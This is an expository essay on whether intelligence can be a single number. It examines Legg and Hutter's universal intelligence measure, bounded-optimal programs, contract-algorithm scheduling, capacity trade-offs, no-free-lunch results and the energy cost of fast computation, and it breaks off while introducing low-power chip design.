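# Is intelligence a single quantity? How time and cost limits change which computation is best

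## What would it mean for intelligence to be a single quantity?

If intelligence were a single quantity, one number could express how intelligent a system is. Given any two people, animals or machines, one would be more intelligent than the other or they would be equal. Psychologists have used such a number for people, the IQ score, since the early twentieth century, and computer scientists have proposed similar numbers for machines. Critics usually object that intelligence consists of many skills, and that a person or program can be strong in some and weak in others. Another objection comes from the study of computation and applies even to a single skill. The best way to compute an answer depends on how much time, hardware, energy and money are available, so which of two systems performs better can change when those limits change.

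Suppose there are two systems, Quick and Slow. Quick answers each exam question in one second and gets 70% right, and extra time doesn't improve its answers. Slow takes an hour per question and gets 95% right, but gives no answer if stopped early. Which is more intelligent? Slow gives better answers to a user who can wait an hour, but no answer to a user who has only a minute.

A scalar is a quantity that one number fully specifies, such as mass. Any two masses are either equal or one is greater. A scalar measure of intelligence would likewise rate any two systems as equal or one as more intelligent. A partial order, by contrast, can leave some pairs unranked.

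The budget is the time, energy, hardware or money that a system may use on a task. A performance profile is a curve showing how good the system's answer is at each budget. With time as the budget, Quick's profile jumps from 0 to 70 at one second and then stays flat, while Slow's stays at 0 until one hour and then jumps to 95. One system dominates another if it does at least as well at every budget and better at some. Neither Quick nor Slow dominates the other, because Quick leads from one second until one hour and Slow leads from then on. A system that got 75 questions right after a second and 96 after an hour would dominate both.

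Quick and Slow both lie on what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of options that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. Slow gets 25 more answers right than Quick, but the user has to wait an hour for them. A system that took ten minutes to get 60 right would not be on the frontier, because Quick is both faster and more accurate.

Speed can mean latency, the delay between a request or event and the response to it, or throughput, the total work done per unit of time over all users or tasks. Quick, taking one question at a time, has a latency of one second and a throughput of 3,600 questions an hour. Slow has a latency of an hour, but if it can work on 10,000 questions at once, its throughput is nearly three times Quick's. A language model produces text one token at a time, each about as long as a short word, so a user waits first for the opening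 token and then for the rest. The roboticist Eric Jang put the first wait at about half a second for the large models of mid-2025 and 200 to 400 milliseconds for smaller ones. He estimates in *Ultra Instinct* (2025) that human conversation switches five to ten times a second.

A rule for how much each budget counts turns a profile into a single number. Suppose a share *w* of exam questions allow an hour and the rest allow one second. Quick gets 70 in 100 right whatever *w* is, and Slow gets 95*w* in 100, so Slow scores higher only when *w* exceeds 70/95, or about 0.74. The dominating system beats both for every *w*. In general, if one profile lies above another, no weighting can reverse their order, and if the profiles cross, which one scores higher depends on the weighting. Any single number for intelligence therefore rests on a weighting of tasks and budgets, even if that weighting is unstated.

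### Universal intelligence

The most explicit proposal for a single number does state its weighting. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to "humans, dogs, flies, robots" and chatbots. They could not use IQ, because an IQ score only compares a person with a group of other people. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) instead starts from the informal definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then makes each part of it precise.

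An agent, in their framework, is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The two take turns. A game of chess fits this scheme, and so does an exam. The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols work as follows.

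- π (pi) is the agent: a rule that takes the whole history of the interaction so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all computable ones, meaning those whose behaviour a computer program could simulate, chance included. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over chance.
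- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it on some fixed computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long random string generally has no description much shorter than itself.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to specify weighs 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits weighs about a millionth.
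- Υ (upsilon) is the result, a single real number.

The weights encode Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although one fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for weighting those environments.

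The measure gives plausible results in simple cases. An agent that acts at random scores low. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. This agent also outranks Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which excels in one environment of small weight and fails in the rest. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, scores highest. It weighs every computable environment by its simplicity and its fit with past experience, then picks the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, and none can calculate Υ exactly, because no program computes K in general. This is why a practical test does not follow directly from the definition, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges.

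The formula doesn't penalize an agent for the computation it uses. The agent and environment take turns, so the environment waits however long the next action takes. An exam set up this way would rank Slow above Quick. Legg and Hutter chose this deliberately. They call resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that the limits are superfluous if they are an unavoidable fact about the world, and wrong if they are not, since a vastly more powerful kind of computer that escaped them would surely still count as intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would rate the rat above the person because its brain is smaller. They would even count an agent that looked up its answers in an impossibly large table as highly intelligent if it did well in enough environments. They regard efficiency as a goal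 of AI research, separate from the definition of intelligence.

The rat is a good argument against dividing by brain size, but a weaker one for the claim that time is irrelevant, because nothing in the example suggests that the rat is slow. Our intuitions would be far less settled about a rat that needed ninety years for each problem. A defender of the measure could also model a task with a clock as an environment in which each turn is a tick and a slow agent keeps sending "no action yet" until it is ready. This accounts for time, but the score then belongs to a program together with the machine that runs it, and the weights 2^(−K(μ)) determine how much environments that require quick action count relative to those that allow delay.

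In Legg and Hutter's framework, one agent can earn more reward at first and another more in the long run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in each cycle. After 100 cycles the totals are 90 and 36, but the explorer catches up at cycle 640 and leads after that. They say that which agent is better depends on how one values early reward against late reward. The standard remedy is a discount rate, a parameter that shrinks future rewards, but they wanted a single definition that didn't vary with a parameter. So they required each environment to bound its total reward, which builds a preference between early and late reward into the environments.

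The computer scientist Pei Wang, whose own definition Legg and Hutter criticised, answers in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that limited resources are a defining feature of intelligence. Every real system has finite hardware and must handle new goals that arrive at times it did not choose, with deadlines. Wang grants that any theory idealises, but he objects that systems with and without limits have fundamentally different properties, and that a limited system does not necessarily approach the unlimited one as its resources grow. If he is right, closeness to AIXI is a poor measure of machines that people can build. The definition alone cannot settle how far he is right, because that depends on the problem.

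### The choice of reference machine

The weights also depend on the choice of reference machine, because K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ on that machine. Moving to another machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, because the new machine can run a translator for the old one. That limit is enough for many purposes in the theory of computation, but it may not be enough for ranking agents, since a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter admitted that a new reference machine could change the relative intelligence of two agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents and simple reference machines.

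Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any given version of AIXI there is a reference machine on which that agent scores almost 0 while the best possible score is almost 1. Their proof uses an environment in which one particular first action brings a reward of 0 for ever and any other brings the maximum reward for ever. They choose a reference machine on which this environment is so simple to specify that it takes 99.9 per cent of the total weight. An agent that starts with the fatal action then scores below 0.001, and every other agent scores above 0.999, however they would do in other environments. If the fatal action is the one AIXI takes first, the theoretically most intelligent agent falls to the bottom of the scale. Leike and Hutter also used a related construction, in which any departure from a chosen pattern of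 behaviour brings zero reward for ever. It shows that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the top on some reference machine.

These are worst cases, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. Leike and Hutter describe an earlier attempt to single out the simplest machines by how easily each can simulate the others, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring a short translator to some agreed reference machine only moves the choice to that reference machine. Sensible machines may well give the same ranking for most pairs of agents that anyone cares about, but no theorem guarantees it, and Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is relative to the machine.

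Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other over the set of all computable environments. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some, so the comparison needs no weights. The reason is that for any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards what the first does where their behavior first differs and punishes what the second does. Dominance can rank agents only over a narrower range of tasks, which for Quick and Slow was one exam.

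### Charging for computation

The simplest way to account for computation is to divide by the amount used. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed measuring how rare an outcome a system could bring about, among all possible outcomes, and dividing that by the resources it used. Robin Hanson, an economist, replied in the comments on the blog Overcoming Bias that this "really won't do". He preferred a production function, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of all its inputs. A performance profile is a production function with one input.

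Quick and Slow show why Hanson had a point. If we divide each score by the seconds spent, Quick gets 70 and Slow gets about 0.03. If the questions are yes-or-no, a program that guesses at random in a thousandth of a second gets 50,000, beating both. Yudkowsky conceded in a follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, that the division was "handwaving". He still wanted resources to count, because otherwise natural selection, with billions of years and an immense number of trials, would look as intelligent as human engineers. He wrote that this gives an ordering by better performance with the same resources, and he thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering. Hanson acknowledged a difficulty with his own proposal too, which is that someone must decide how to group very different tasks and inputs, and which inputs to call intelligence.

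### Who says that intelligence is one-dimensional?

The best-known dispute over whether intelligence is a single quantity concerns the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argues that machines of human-level ability could soon give rise to machines far beyond it. In a review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) listed several assumptions he attributed to Bostrom, among them that intelligence has "a well-defined, one-dimensional value". Bostrom writes differential equations for the growth of intelligence. Davis expected the reply that these are a simplification, but he objected that Bostrom's conclusions depend on the simplification, especially the conclusion that machines would pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence. He accepted that processing speed and memory size are single quantities, but said that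 nobody knows how they relate to intelligence and that extra speed by itself only saves time.

In *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (February 2015), MIRI replied that Davis had attributed stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom made. Bostrom offers the equations for illustration only, calls the single dimension a simplifying assumption, and notes that one could represent ability as a surface in a space of many dimensions. He also warns that an AI with an IQ of 6,455 might turn out to be a bundle of special-purpose programs for solving test questions. Following the philosopher David Chalmers, MIRI then restated the argument without the word "intelligence", saying that if systems program better than people, they could build systems that program better still, and that other reasoning abilities might rise along with programming.

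MIRI's account of what Bostrom asserted is more accurate than Davis's. But Davis is still partly right about what the argument needs, because the restated version still requires that gains in programming bring gains in the other abilities. That is a claim about correlation, which only evidence can establish. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares have since fully conceded the point about definition. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a web page they wrote to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No" and links to Davis's review, while maintaining that AI could still far surpass people.

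So hardly anyone in this dispute claims that intelligence literally lies on a single scale. When the participants mention several dimensions, they mostly mean several skills, such as programming, persuasion or painting. Budgets come up mainly in Davis's remark about speed. The argument from budgets is separate and has four steps.

1. Every real system has limited resources. Legg and Hutter could accept this and still call it superfluous. The limits matter to a ranking only if they force a trade, so that a system which answers at once must give up something that a patient one can keep. The test is whether fast computation costs more than slow computation, and why.

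2. The best computation depends on the limits. On one and the same machine, the program that gives the best answer within a second may differ from the program that gives the best answer within an hour. For well-defined problems, computer scientists can check this by comparing the programs.

3. Different limits favour different systems. This does not follow from step 2 alone. An engineer could store Quick and Slow on one machine and add a rule that chooses between them by the time available, and the combination would dominate either part, apart from the cost of storing both and of choosing. The step therefore needs evidence that such a switch is often too expensive or too late. One place to look is tasks in which a correct answer loses its value while the system is still computing it. Another is whether the fast and cheap AI systems that companies sell differ in kind from the slow and costly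 ones, and whether rankings of AI systems in fact reverse when testers change the time or money allowed.

4. A comparison between systems must state the limits. There is one exception. Where a system dominates its rivals over every budget that anyone would use, the same system wins under all of them, and leaving the budget out does no harm. If such cases are common, a single scale may be a good approximation even though the definition fails, and the fact that AI test scores tend to rise together is the main reason to suspect that they are. How far AI could surpass people is a further question, which step 4 leaves open.

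## Does the best program change with the time allowed?

We can't say which program is best for a given amount of time without a definition of "best" that counts thinking time. Russell and Subramanian (1995) proposed one in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They started from perfect rationality, an ideal in economics and philosophy under which an agent always takes the action with the highest expected value given what it has observed. No machine can do this in a non-trivial environment, because working out the best action takes time and the situation changes in the meantime. AI researchers had mostly aimed at a weaker standard that Russell and Subramanian call calculative rationality, under which the program eventually returns the action that was right when it began. Their example is a chess program that finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes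 that Hutter's ideal agent AIXI also maximises expected reward without accounting for its own computation.

A machine could instead decide, before each choice, how best to spend its thinking time. But that decision also takes time, and it is often harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian therefore stopped judging single decisions and judged whole programs, since a program is the thing a designer actually controls. A program is bounded-optimal if it is

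l_opt = the program l, among all those that machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E).

Here E is the environment, or a set of environments with probabilities, and V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs l in E. The utility depends on the whole history of the environment, including when each action occurs, so slow thinking lowers V whenever acting late does harm. For example, a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory that plays tournament chess against grandmasters can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected result under the tournament's time limits. Nobody knows which one, but a real machine can meet this standard.

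For a fixed machine, environment and utility function, V gives every program a number, so all programs can be ranked on one scale. But each combination of the three has its own scale, and the best program on one may not be the best on another.

### A mail sorter and three kinds of time pressure

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends it to a bin before the next one arrives. The designer has a stock of decision procedures, such as neural networks of different sizes. Each has a run time and a quality, here the probability that it picks the right bin.

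If the deadline is fixed and known, the best program runs the single most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but every second costs a fixed amount *c*, as when a taxi is waiting, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest quality minus *c* times its run time. If the designer knows only how likely the deadline is to fall at each moment, the best program generally runs a short procedure, then longer ones. When a signal announces the next letter, it acts on the best answer it has finished.

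Their worked example has three procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and run times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The first is best for a known deadline of 3 seconds, the second for 6 seconds and the third for 10 seconds. If the deadline instead falls uniformly at random between 0 and 10 seconds, the third procedure has a 0.3 chance of finishing in time, so its expected score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The second procedure's expected score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which makes it the best choice. The best procedure changes even though the longest possible deadline is still 10 seconds, because the designer no longer knows when time will run out.

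Changing the time pressure does not always change which procedure is best. All three procedures happen to score 0.1 per second of run time, so with a fixed penalty of *c* per second, the third is best whenever *c* is below 0.1, and none is worth running when *c* is above 0.1.

Russell and Subramanian also simulated the sorter. They assumed forty networks with run times from 1 to 40 seconds. Accuracy rose steeply and then levelled off, from about 59% after one second to 83% after two and 99% after five. Letters arrived at random, and the average gap between them varied between simulations. The best sequence of networks and the best single network both scored highest at about six letters a minute, where the sequence was ahead by about 7% without any extra hardware. When letters came every one to four seconds on average, a few short networks did better than one longer one. The sequence's advantage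 also grew as arrival times became less regular. These results depend on an assumed accuracy curve, and 7% is a modest gain, but they suggest that a well-designed mixture of networks can cope with many different deadlines.

### A price at which two programs change places

Suppose program A scores 0.60 after 1 second and program B scores 0.90 after 10 seconds. If each second subtracts *c* from the score, A's net score is 0.60 − *c* and B's is 0.90 − 10*c*. These are equal when *c* = 0.30/9, or about 0.033 per second. B is better when *c* is smaller than this, and A when it is larger. A designer could also run A and then B, which takes 11 seconds. The table gives the expected score of each option under five kinds of time pressure.

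| Time pressure | A | B | A, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known deadline of 5 seconds | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Known deadline of 10 seconds | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Each second costs 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Each second costs 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Deadline at random within 20 seconds | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

Every column has the highest score in at least one row. Running both programs is by far the best choice when the deadline is random, but it fails when the deadline is exactly 10 seconds, because spending one second on A makes B finish late.

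Which of two methods is better can depend on the time allowed, even when both take equally long to run. In *Computationally-Optimal Real-Resource Strategies for Independent, Uninterruptible Methods*, Einav and Fehling (1990) describe a computer responding to a gas leak on a space station. It simulates possible responses one after another until it must act, then carries out the lowest-cost plan it has found. In their numerical example, doing nothing costs 2. Each run of method 1 gives a plan that costs 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. For method 2 the probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. With time for one run, method 1 is better, with an expected cost of 0.7 against 0.9. With time for three runs of a single method, method 2 is better, at about 0.19 against 0.22. Only the lowest-cost plan is used, so over several runs method 2's higher chance of finding a zero-cost plan matters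 more than its higher risk of producing a bad one. The best strategy for three runs mixes the methods and has an expected cost of about 0.15.

For a given machine and task, the best program can depend on the time allowed. This matters less the closer a single program can come to the best one at every deadline.

### One program for every deadline

Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of program that trade time for quality. A contract algorithm needs its run time set in advance and may have no answer if someone stops it early. For example, a planner might first choose how detailed a map to use, based on the time available. An interruptible algorithm can give its best answer so far at any moment. Contract algorithms are often easier to write, but they seem to need a different setting for every deadline.

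In *Composing Real-Time Systems*, Russell and Zilberstein (1991) showed how to turn any contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The computer runs it with a budget of 1 second, then starts again with 2 seconds, then 4, 8, and so on, keeping the result of the longest finished run. After the first second, it always has the result of a run at least a quarter as long as the time elapsed.

The factor of four comes from adding up the runs. The runs of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2ᵏ seconds take 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 seconds in total. The worst moment to interrupt is just before a run ends, when its time is gone and its result is not yet available. Just before the run of 2ᵏ seconds ends, the longest finished run is the previous one, of 2ᵏ⁻¹ seconds. Dividing the elapsed time by the length of that run gives

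(2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1) / 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 4 − 1/2ᵏ⁻¹,

which is always a little less than 4. A user who interrupts just before 15 seconds, for example, loses the 8-second run and gets the result of the 4-second run, and 15/4 is 3.75. Just before 31 seconds the ratio is 31/8, or 3.875.

No other growth rate improves on doubling. If each run is *r* times as long as the one before, the worst ratio approaches *r*²/(*r* − 1), which is 4 when *r* is 2 and 4.5 when *r* is either 1.5 or 3. Slower growth spends too much time on short runs, and faster growth makes the user wait too long for the next result. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999) proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* that no schedule on a single processor, even an irregular one, has a worst ratio below 4.

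*Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) gives a short proof that no schedule on one processor can keep the worst ratio below four for ever. Let Hₖ be the time at which run *k* ends, so that run *k* lasts Hₖ − Hₖ₋₁. If the worst ratio is at most R, the next run must end by R times that length, so Hₖ₊₁ ≤ R(Hₖ − Hₖ₋₁). Write Pₖ for the growth factor Hₖ₊₁/Hₖ. Dividing both sides by Hₖ gives Pₖ ≤ R(1 − 1/Pₖ₋₁). Suppose R is less than 4. Since *x*²/(*x* − 1) is at least 4 for every *x* above 1, R(1 − 1/*x*) is always less than *x*, so each growth factor must be smaller than the one before. The factors can't fall below 1, so they approach some limit *d*, which must satisfy *d* ≤ R(1 − 1/*d*). No such *d* exists when R is less than 4, so R must be at least 4.

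This result means that a machine four times as fast, running the restarting program, does at least as well at every deadline as a specialist program designed for that deadline on the original machine. Russell and Subramanian used this to build what they call a universal program, which runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, one after another. With their three procedures, it runs nothing for the first deadline, the first procedure for the second and third, and the third procedure for the fourth. On a machine four times as fast, this program reaches a quality of 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The best sequence for a random deadline within 10 seconds, run on the original machine, reaches 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7, so the universal program does at least as well at every deadline. In their mail-sorter simulation, the universal program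 on the faster machine had higher throughput and accuracy than the specialists at every arrival rate they tried.

Theorists routinely ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms. By that standard, which Russell and Subramanian call asymptotic bounded optimality, one program can be best for every deadline. A program has this property if it would match any rival when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor. They expected such programs to stay good over a fairly wide range of machine speeds. This is a serious argument for a single ranking of programs. The factor of four lost by restarting is small beside the factor of 3,600 between Quick and Slow, the two exam-takers. If restarting always slowed programs by so little, the ranking by deadline would matter mainly to engineers who need the last factor of four.

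### What restarting costs

The guarantee concerns time, and a factor of four in time can mean a large or a small loss in quality. Suppose the restarting program uses A's method for budgets under 10 seconds and B's method for longer ones. Its runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds all return A's score of 0.60. The 16-second run returns 0.90, but if each run uses its whole budget, that run ends at 31 seconds. From 10 to 31 seconds, then, program B scores 0.90 and the restarting program scores 0.60. A designer who knew there were only two methods could avoid most of this loss by running A and then B, but B's answer would still not be ready by 10 seconds.

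Very short deadlines are worse, because the guarantee begins only when the first run has finished. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a 2025 paper that uses such schedules as a test case, points out that no schedule has a bounded ratio if the interruption can come arbitrarily early. In theory, an infinite series of ever shorter runs before the first second avoids the problem, but a real machine needs some minimum time to do anything. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) describes the ratio as a trade-off between processor speed and resilience to interruptions. A designer can increase resilience by using a faster processor, but only if one is available, which is a serious restriction for machines that must control moving objects.

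Restarting also doesn't settle when the program should stop. The universal program can stop at a signal if one announces the deadline. When each second instead carries a penalty, there is no signal, and the best time to stop depends on the size of the penalty. At 0.05 per second, a program should stop after A, and it loses 0.20 if it goes on to B. Russell and Subramanian solve this by giving the program an aspiration level, a quality at which it stops. This single number is enough, but a designer needs to know the penalty to calculate it, so the universal program still depends partly on its budget.

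The objection applies more directly to energy, because every discarded run uses some. Just after a run ends, nearly half of all the computation so far has gone into earlier runs that no longer matter. Just before the next run ends, the waste is about three quarters. A user who cares only about delay may not mind, but a user running on a battery might. Extra processors shorten the delay without solving this problem. Bernstein and colleagues proved that with *m* processors the best possible ratio is (*m* + 1)^((*m* + 1)/*m*) / *m*, which is 4 for one processor, about 2.6 for two and 1.4 for ten, and approaches 1 as *m* grows. But ten processors working for 1.4 seconds use 14 seconds of processor time to guarantee the result of a one-second run, whereas a single processor uses four, so the schedule with the shortest worst-case delay does not use the least energy. All these formulas cover one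 task at a time. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) calls the problem "far more challenging" in more complex settings.

Memory also limits restarting, which needs either one method that works with any budget or a stored copy of every method. The copies may need little extra room. If each method is twice the size of the one before, all the smaller ones together take up less room than the largest. But when the largest method would fill the machine by itself, storing the others means shrinking the largest. Extra time does not always make up for missing memory. By the space hierarchy theorem, there are problems that a machine with too little memory can't solve however long it runs.

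Solving a Rubik's cube involves a trade between memory and the number of moves. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) contrasts two methods. Researchers have used large amounts of computation to find the shortest solution from every starting position, never more than 20 moves, and stored the solutions in a huge lookup table. The fastest people use about 50 moves and rely on a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences, which fit in a short booklet. Giving a person more time wouldn't let them switch to the table, because it is too large to memorise. Griffiths also argues that people break problems into subgoals because their computation is limited, and that a machine with enough computation could plan all the way to the final goal without subgoals. In his view, limits on time, computation and communication produce a distinct kind of intelligence,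 which a system without those limits need not share.

### When there is too little memory for two goals

A small model also shows the difficulty of holding every method at once. In *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, Turner, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) asked when a limit on an agent's capacity forces it to specialise. They measured capacity as the number of bits of information the agent's internal representation can keep about its situation.

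Their simplest example is a line of squares with two rewards on it. If both rewards are to the right, the agent can always move right and needs no information about where it is. If one is to the left and the other to the right, the agent must switch direction, and choosing between two actions takes one bit. With less than one bit, it can't reliably do both.

In the main study, an agent started in the centre of a 3×3 grid and could move up, down, left or right. In each trial, a reward worth 1 was in one of two possible squares around the edge, and an indicator showed the agent which. Turner and colleagues compared six arrangements of the two squares, such as opposite edges, adjacent corners, or a corner and the edge beside it. In one condition the two squares were equally likely to hold the reward, and in the other their probabilities were 0.70 and 0.30. For each number of bits, they calculated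 the representation that let the agent behave as much as possible like an agent without limits.

With enough bits the agent went straight to whichever goal was active, so it was a generalist with no loss on either task. With few bits it specialised in a goal that was closer or more frequent, and hedged when the goals were equally near and equally likely. With a corner and an adjacent edge, for example, it favoured the edge, which is one move away, and did so more strongly when the edge was also the likelier goal. With equally likely goals on opposite edges, it moved towards each with probability 0.5. With equally likely goals in opposite corners, the hardest arrangement, it wandered almost at random.

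Performance never improved as capacity fell, but how much it dropped depended on the arrangement. With opposite edges, one bit was nearly enough because the agent only had to know whether to go up or down. Below one bit, its performance dropped sharply, and it did worse than an agent with the same capacity did on adjacent corners, even though adjacent corners take more information to solve perfectly. Adjacent corners have more in common than opposite edges do, so one crude representation works fairly well for both corners.

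These results bear on the objection that an engineer could add a switch between a quick method and a slow one. In the grid, the indicator is the switch, and using it takes up some of the capacity that the methods need, so an agent with too few bits can't make full use of it. The study therefore supports the claim that limited systems sometimes have to give up one ability to keep another, though not when capacity is ample or the tasks share enough structure. It also partly supports the opposing view, since in this model more capacity never hurts. On any one arrangement, agents that use their capacity as well as possible rank in order of their number of bits, but agents with equal capacity that specialise in different goals have no such ranking.

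The agents here have limited information but unlimited time to think. The results are also calculations about ideal agents on a very small board. The agents hedge partly because of how the researchers measured error. Their measure compares the probabilities of the agent's actions with those of an unlimited agent, and the penalty is infinite if the agent never takes an action that the unlimited agent always takes. If only expected reward counted, an agent with no information would do as well on its first move by always stepping towards one of two equally likely goals on opposite edges as by tossing a coin. Turner and colleagues predict that animals with small brains should be either specialists or hedgers, depending on their environment. They cite mosquitoes that feed mainly on people, and an African kind that feeds on many species, as a case that fits, but the grid calculations don't test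 the prediction.

### Two theorems that look like the same argument

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, states roughly that a computer can solve more problems when it has more time. For example, a program can solve some yes-or-no problems in about *n*² steps on an input of length *n*, but no program can solve them in about *n* steps.

The proof constructs such a problem for a given limit on the number of steps. The input is the text of a program. The correct answer is "no" if that program, run on its own text, would answer "yes" within the limit, and "yes" otherwise. A computer can solve this problem by simulating the program up to the limit, which takes somewhat longer than the limit itself. Every program that stays within the limit fails on at least one input, its own text, because the correct answer there is by definition the opposite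 of the one it gives.

The theorem shows that no general method can make all slow computation fast. For at least some problems, the quality of the best possible answer must depend on the time allowed, so a performance profile can't always be flat. But the theorem doesn't imply that profiles cross. A problem that a computer can solve in *n* steps remains solvable when the limit rises to *n*², so the sets of solvable problems fit inside one another. On that basis alone, machines could be ranked by the time they had. A leads B when delay is heavily penalised because a late answer is worth less than an early one. The theorem also concerns the worst case as inputs grow without limit, and its proof uses a problem invented for the purpose. An engineer can't use it to work out whether a particular task, such as reading postcodes, needs one second or ten.

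People also cite the no-free-lunch theorems against the idea of a single best intelligence. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that if one search algorithm does better than another on one class of problems, it must do correspondingly worse on the rest. A search algorithm is a rule for choosing which option to try next, given the results so far. Suppose there are three boxes, each containing 0 or 1, and a program may open two of them in search of a 1. There are eight ways to fill the boxes, and the program finds a 1 in exactly six of them, whatever rule it follows. The rule for choosing the second box makes no difference because, over all eight fillings, the contents of the first box give no information about the others.

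In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) notes that, averaged over all possible problems, a program that looks for low values by moving downhill does no better than one that moves uphill. The theorems show that an algorithm's success depends on how well it fits the problems that actually occur. He stresses that they are not a reason to treat all problems as equally likely.

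Real problems are not an even mixture of everything possible. Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, report that for a finite set of equally likely problems, all algorithms perform equally on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the values among the options always gives another problem in the set. Almost no sets meet this condition, and practical ones are unlikely to. In a real landscape, for instance, neighbouring points have similar heights, and shuffling the heights destroys that pattern. Turner and colleagues similarly argue that the theorem may explain little about real minds because tasks in nature have structure.

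The no-free-lunch theorems compare algorithms across many problems and count only the options each has tried, not its computing time. By that count, an algorithm that computes for a year before each trial is equal to one that computes for a millisecond. A defender of a single scale can reasonably reply that some problems are more likely than others in the real world, and that a measure of intelligence should weight them accordingly, as Legg and Hutter's does. But weighting problems doesn't help rank programs A and B, whose order reverses on a single problem when the penalty per second passes 0.033.

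## Why does fast computation cost more than slow computation?

The restarting schedule can match any specialist program if it runs on a processor four times as fast. But a faster processor usually uses more energy to do the same calculation. Extra processors also do little to speed up some calculations, because many of the steps can't begin until earlier ones have finished.

### Voltage and speed

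A digital chip is made of transistors, tiny switches that a voltage opens and closes. The chip represents a 1 by charging a short wire, and the transistors attached to it, up to the supply voltage, and a 0 by draining that charge. The amount of charge and the work needed to move each unit of it are both proportional to the voltage, so the energy grows with the voltage squared. *Low-Power Design* (Asanovic, 2000), an MIT lecture on chip design, gives the energy per change as ½CV², where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge that the wire and its transistors hold per volt. Halving the voltage cuts the energy to a quarter.

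A lower voltage also makes the chip slower. A transistor conducts properly only above a threshold voltage, and its current depends on how far the supply exceeds that threshold. A weaker current takes longer to charge the next wire. In a simple textbook model, the delay is proportional to V/(V − Vₜ)², where Vₜ is the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6 volts, lowering the supply from 5 to 2.9 volts makes each switch take about 2.1 times as long, and lowering it to 2 volts makes it take about 4 times as long.

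A slower clock saves energy because it lets the designer lower the voltage. If voltage and clock speed fall in the same proportion, the energy per operation falls with the square of the speed, and power, which is energy per second, falls with the cube. Slowing the clock without lowering the voltage saves no energy per task, as Asanovic pointed out, because the chip still charges the same wires to the same voltage, just over a longer time.

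### Two slow circuits in place of one fast one

In *Low-Power CMOS Digital Design* (1992), Anantha Chandrakasan, Samuel Sheng and Robert Brodersen showed how to lower the voltage without losing throughput. CMOS is the standard technology for digital chips. At the time, designers judged a circuit mainly by its speed and area. The group was working on a portable multimedia terminal, and conventional methods would have made its battery too heavy.

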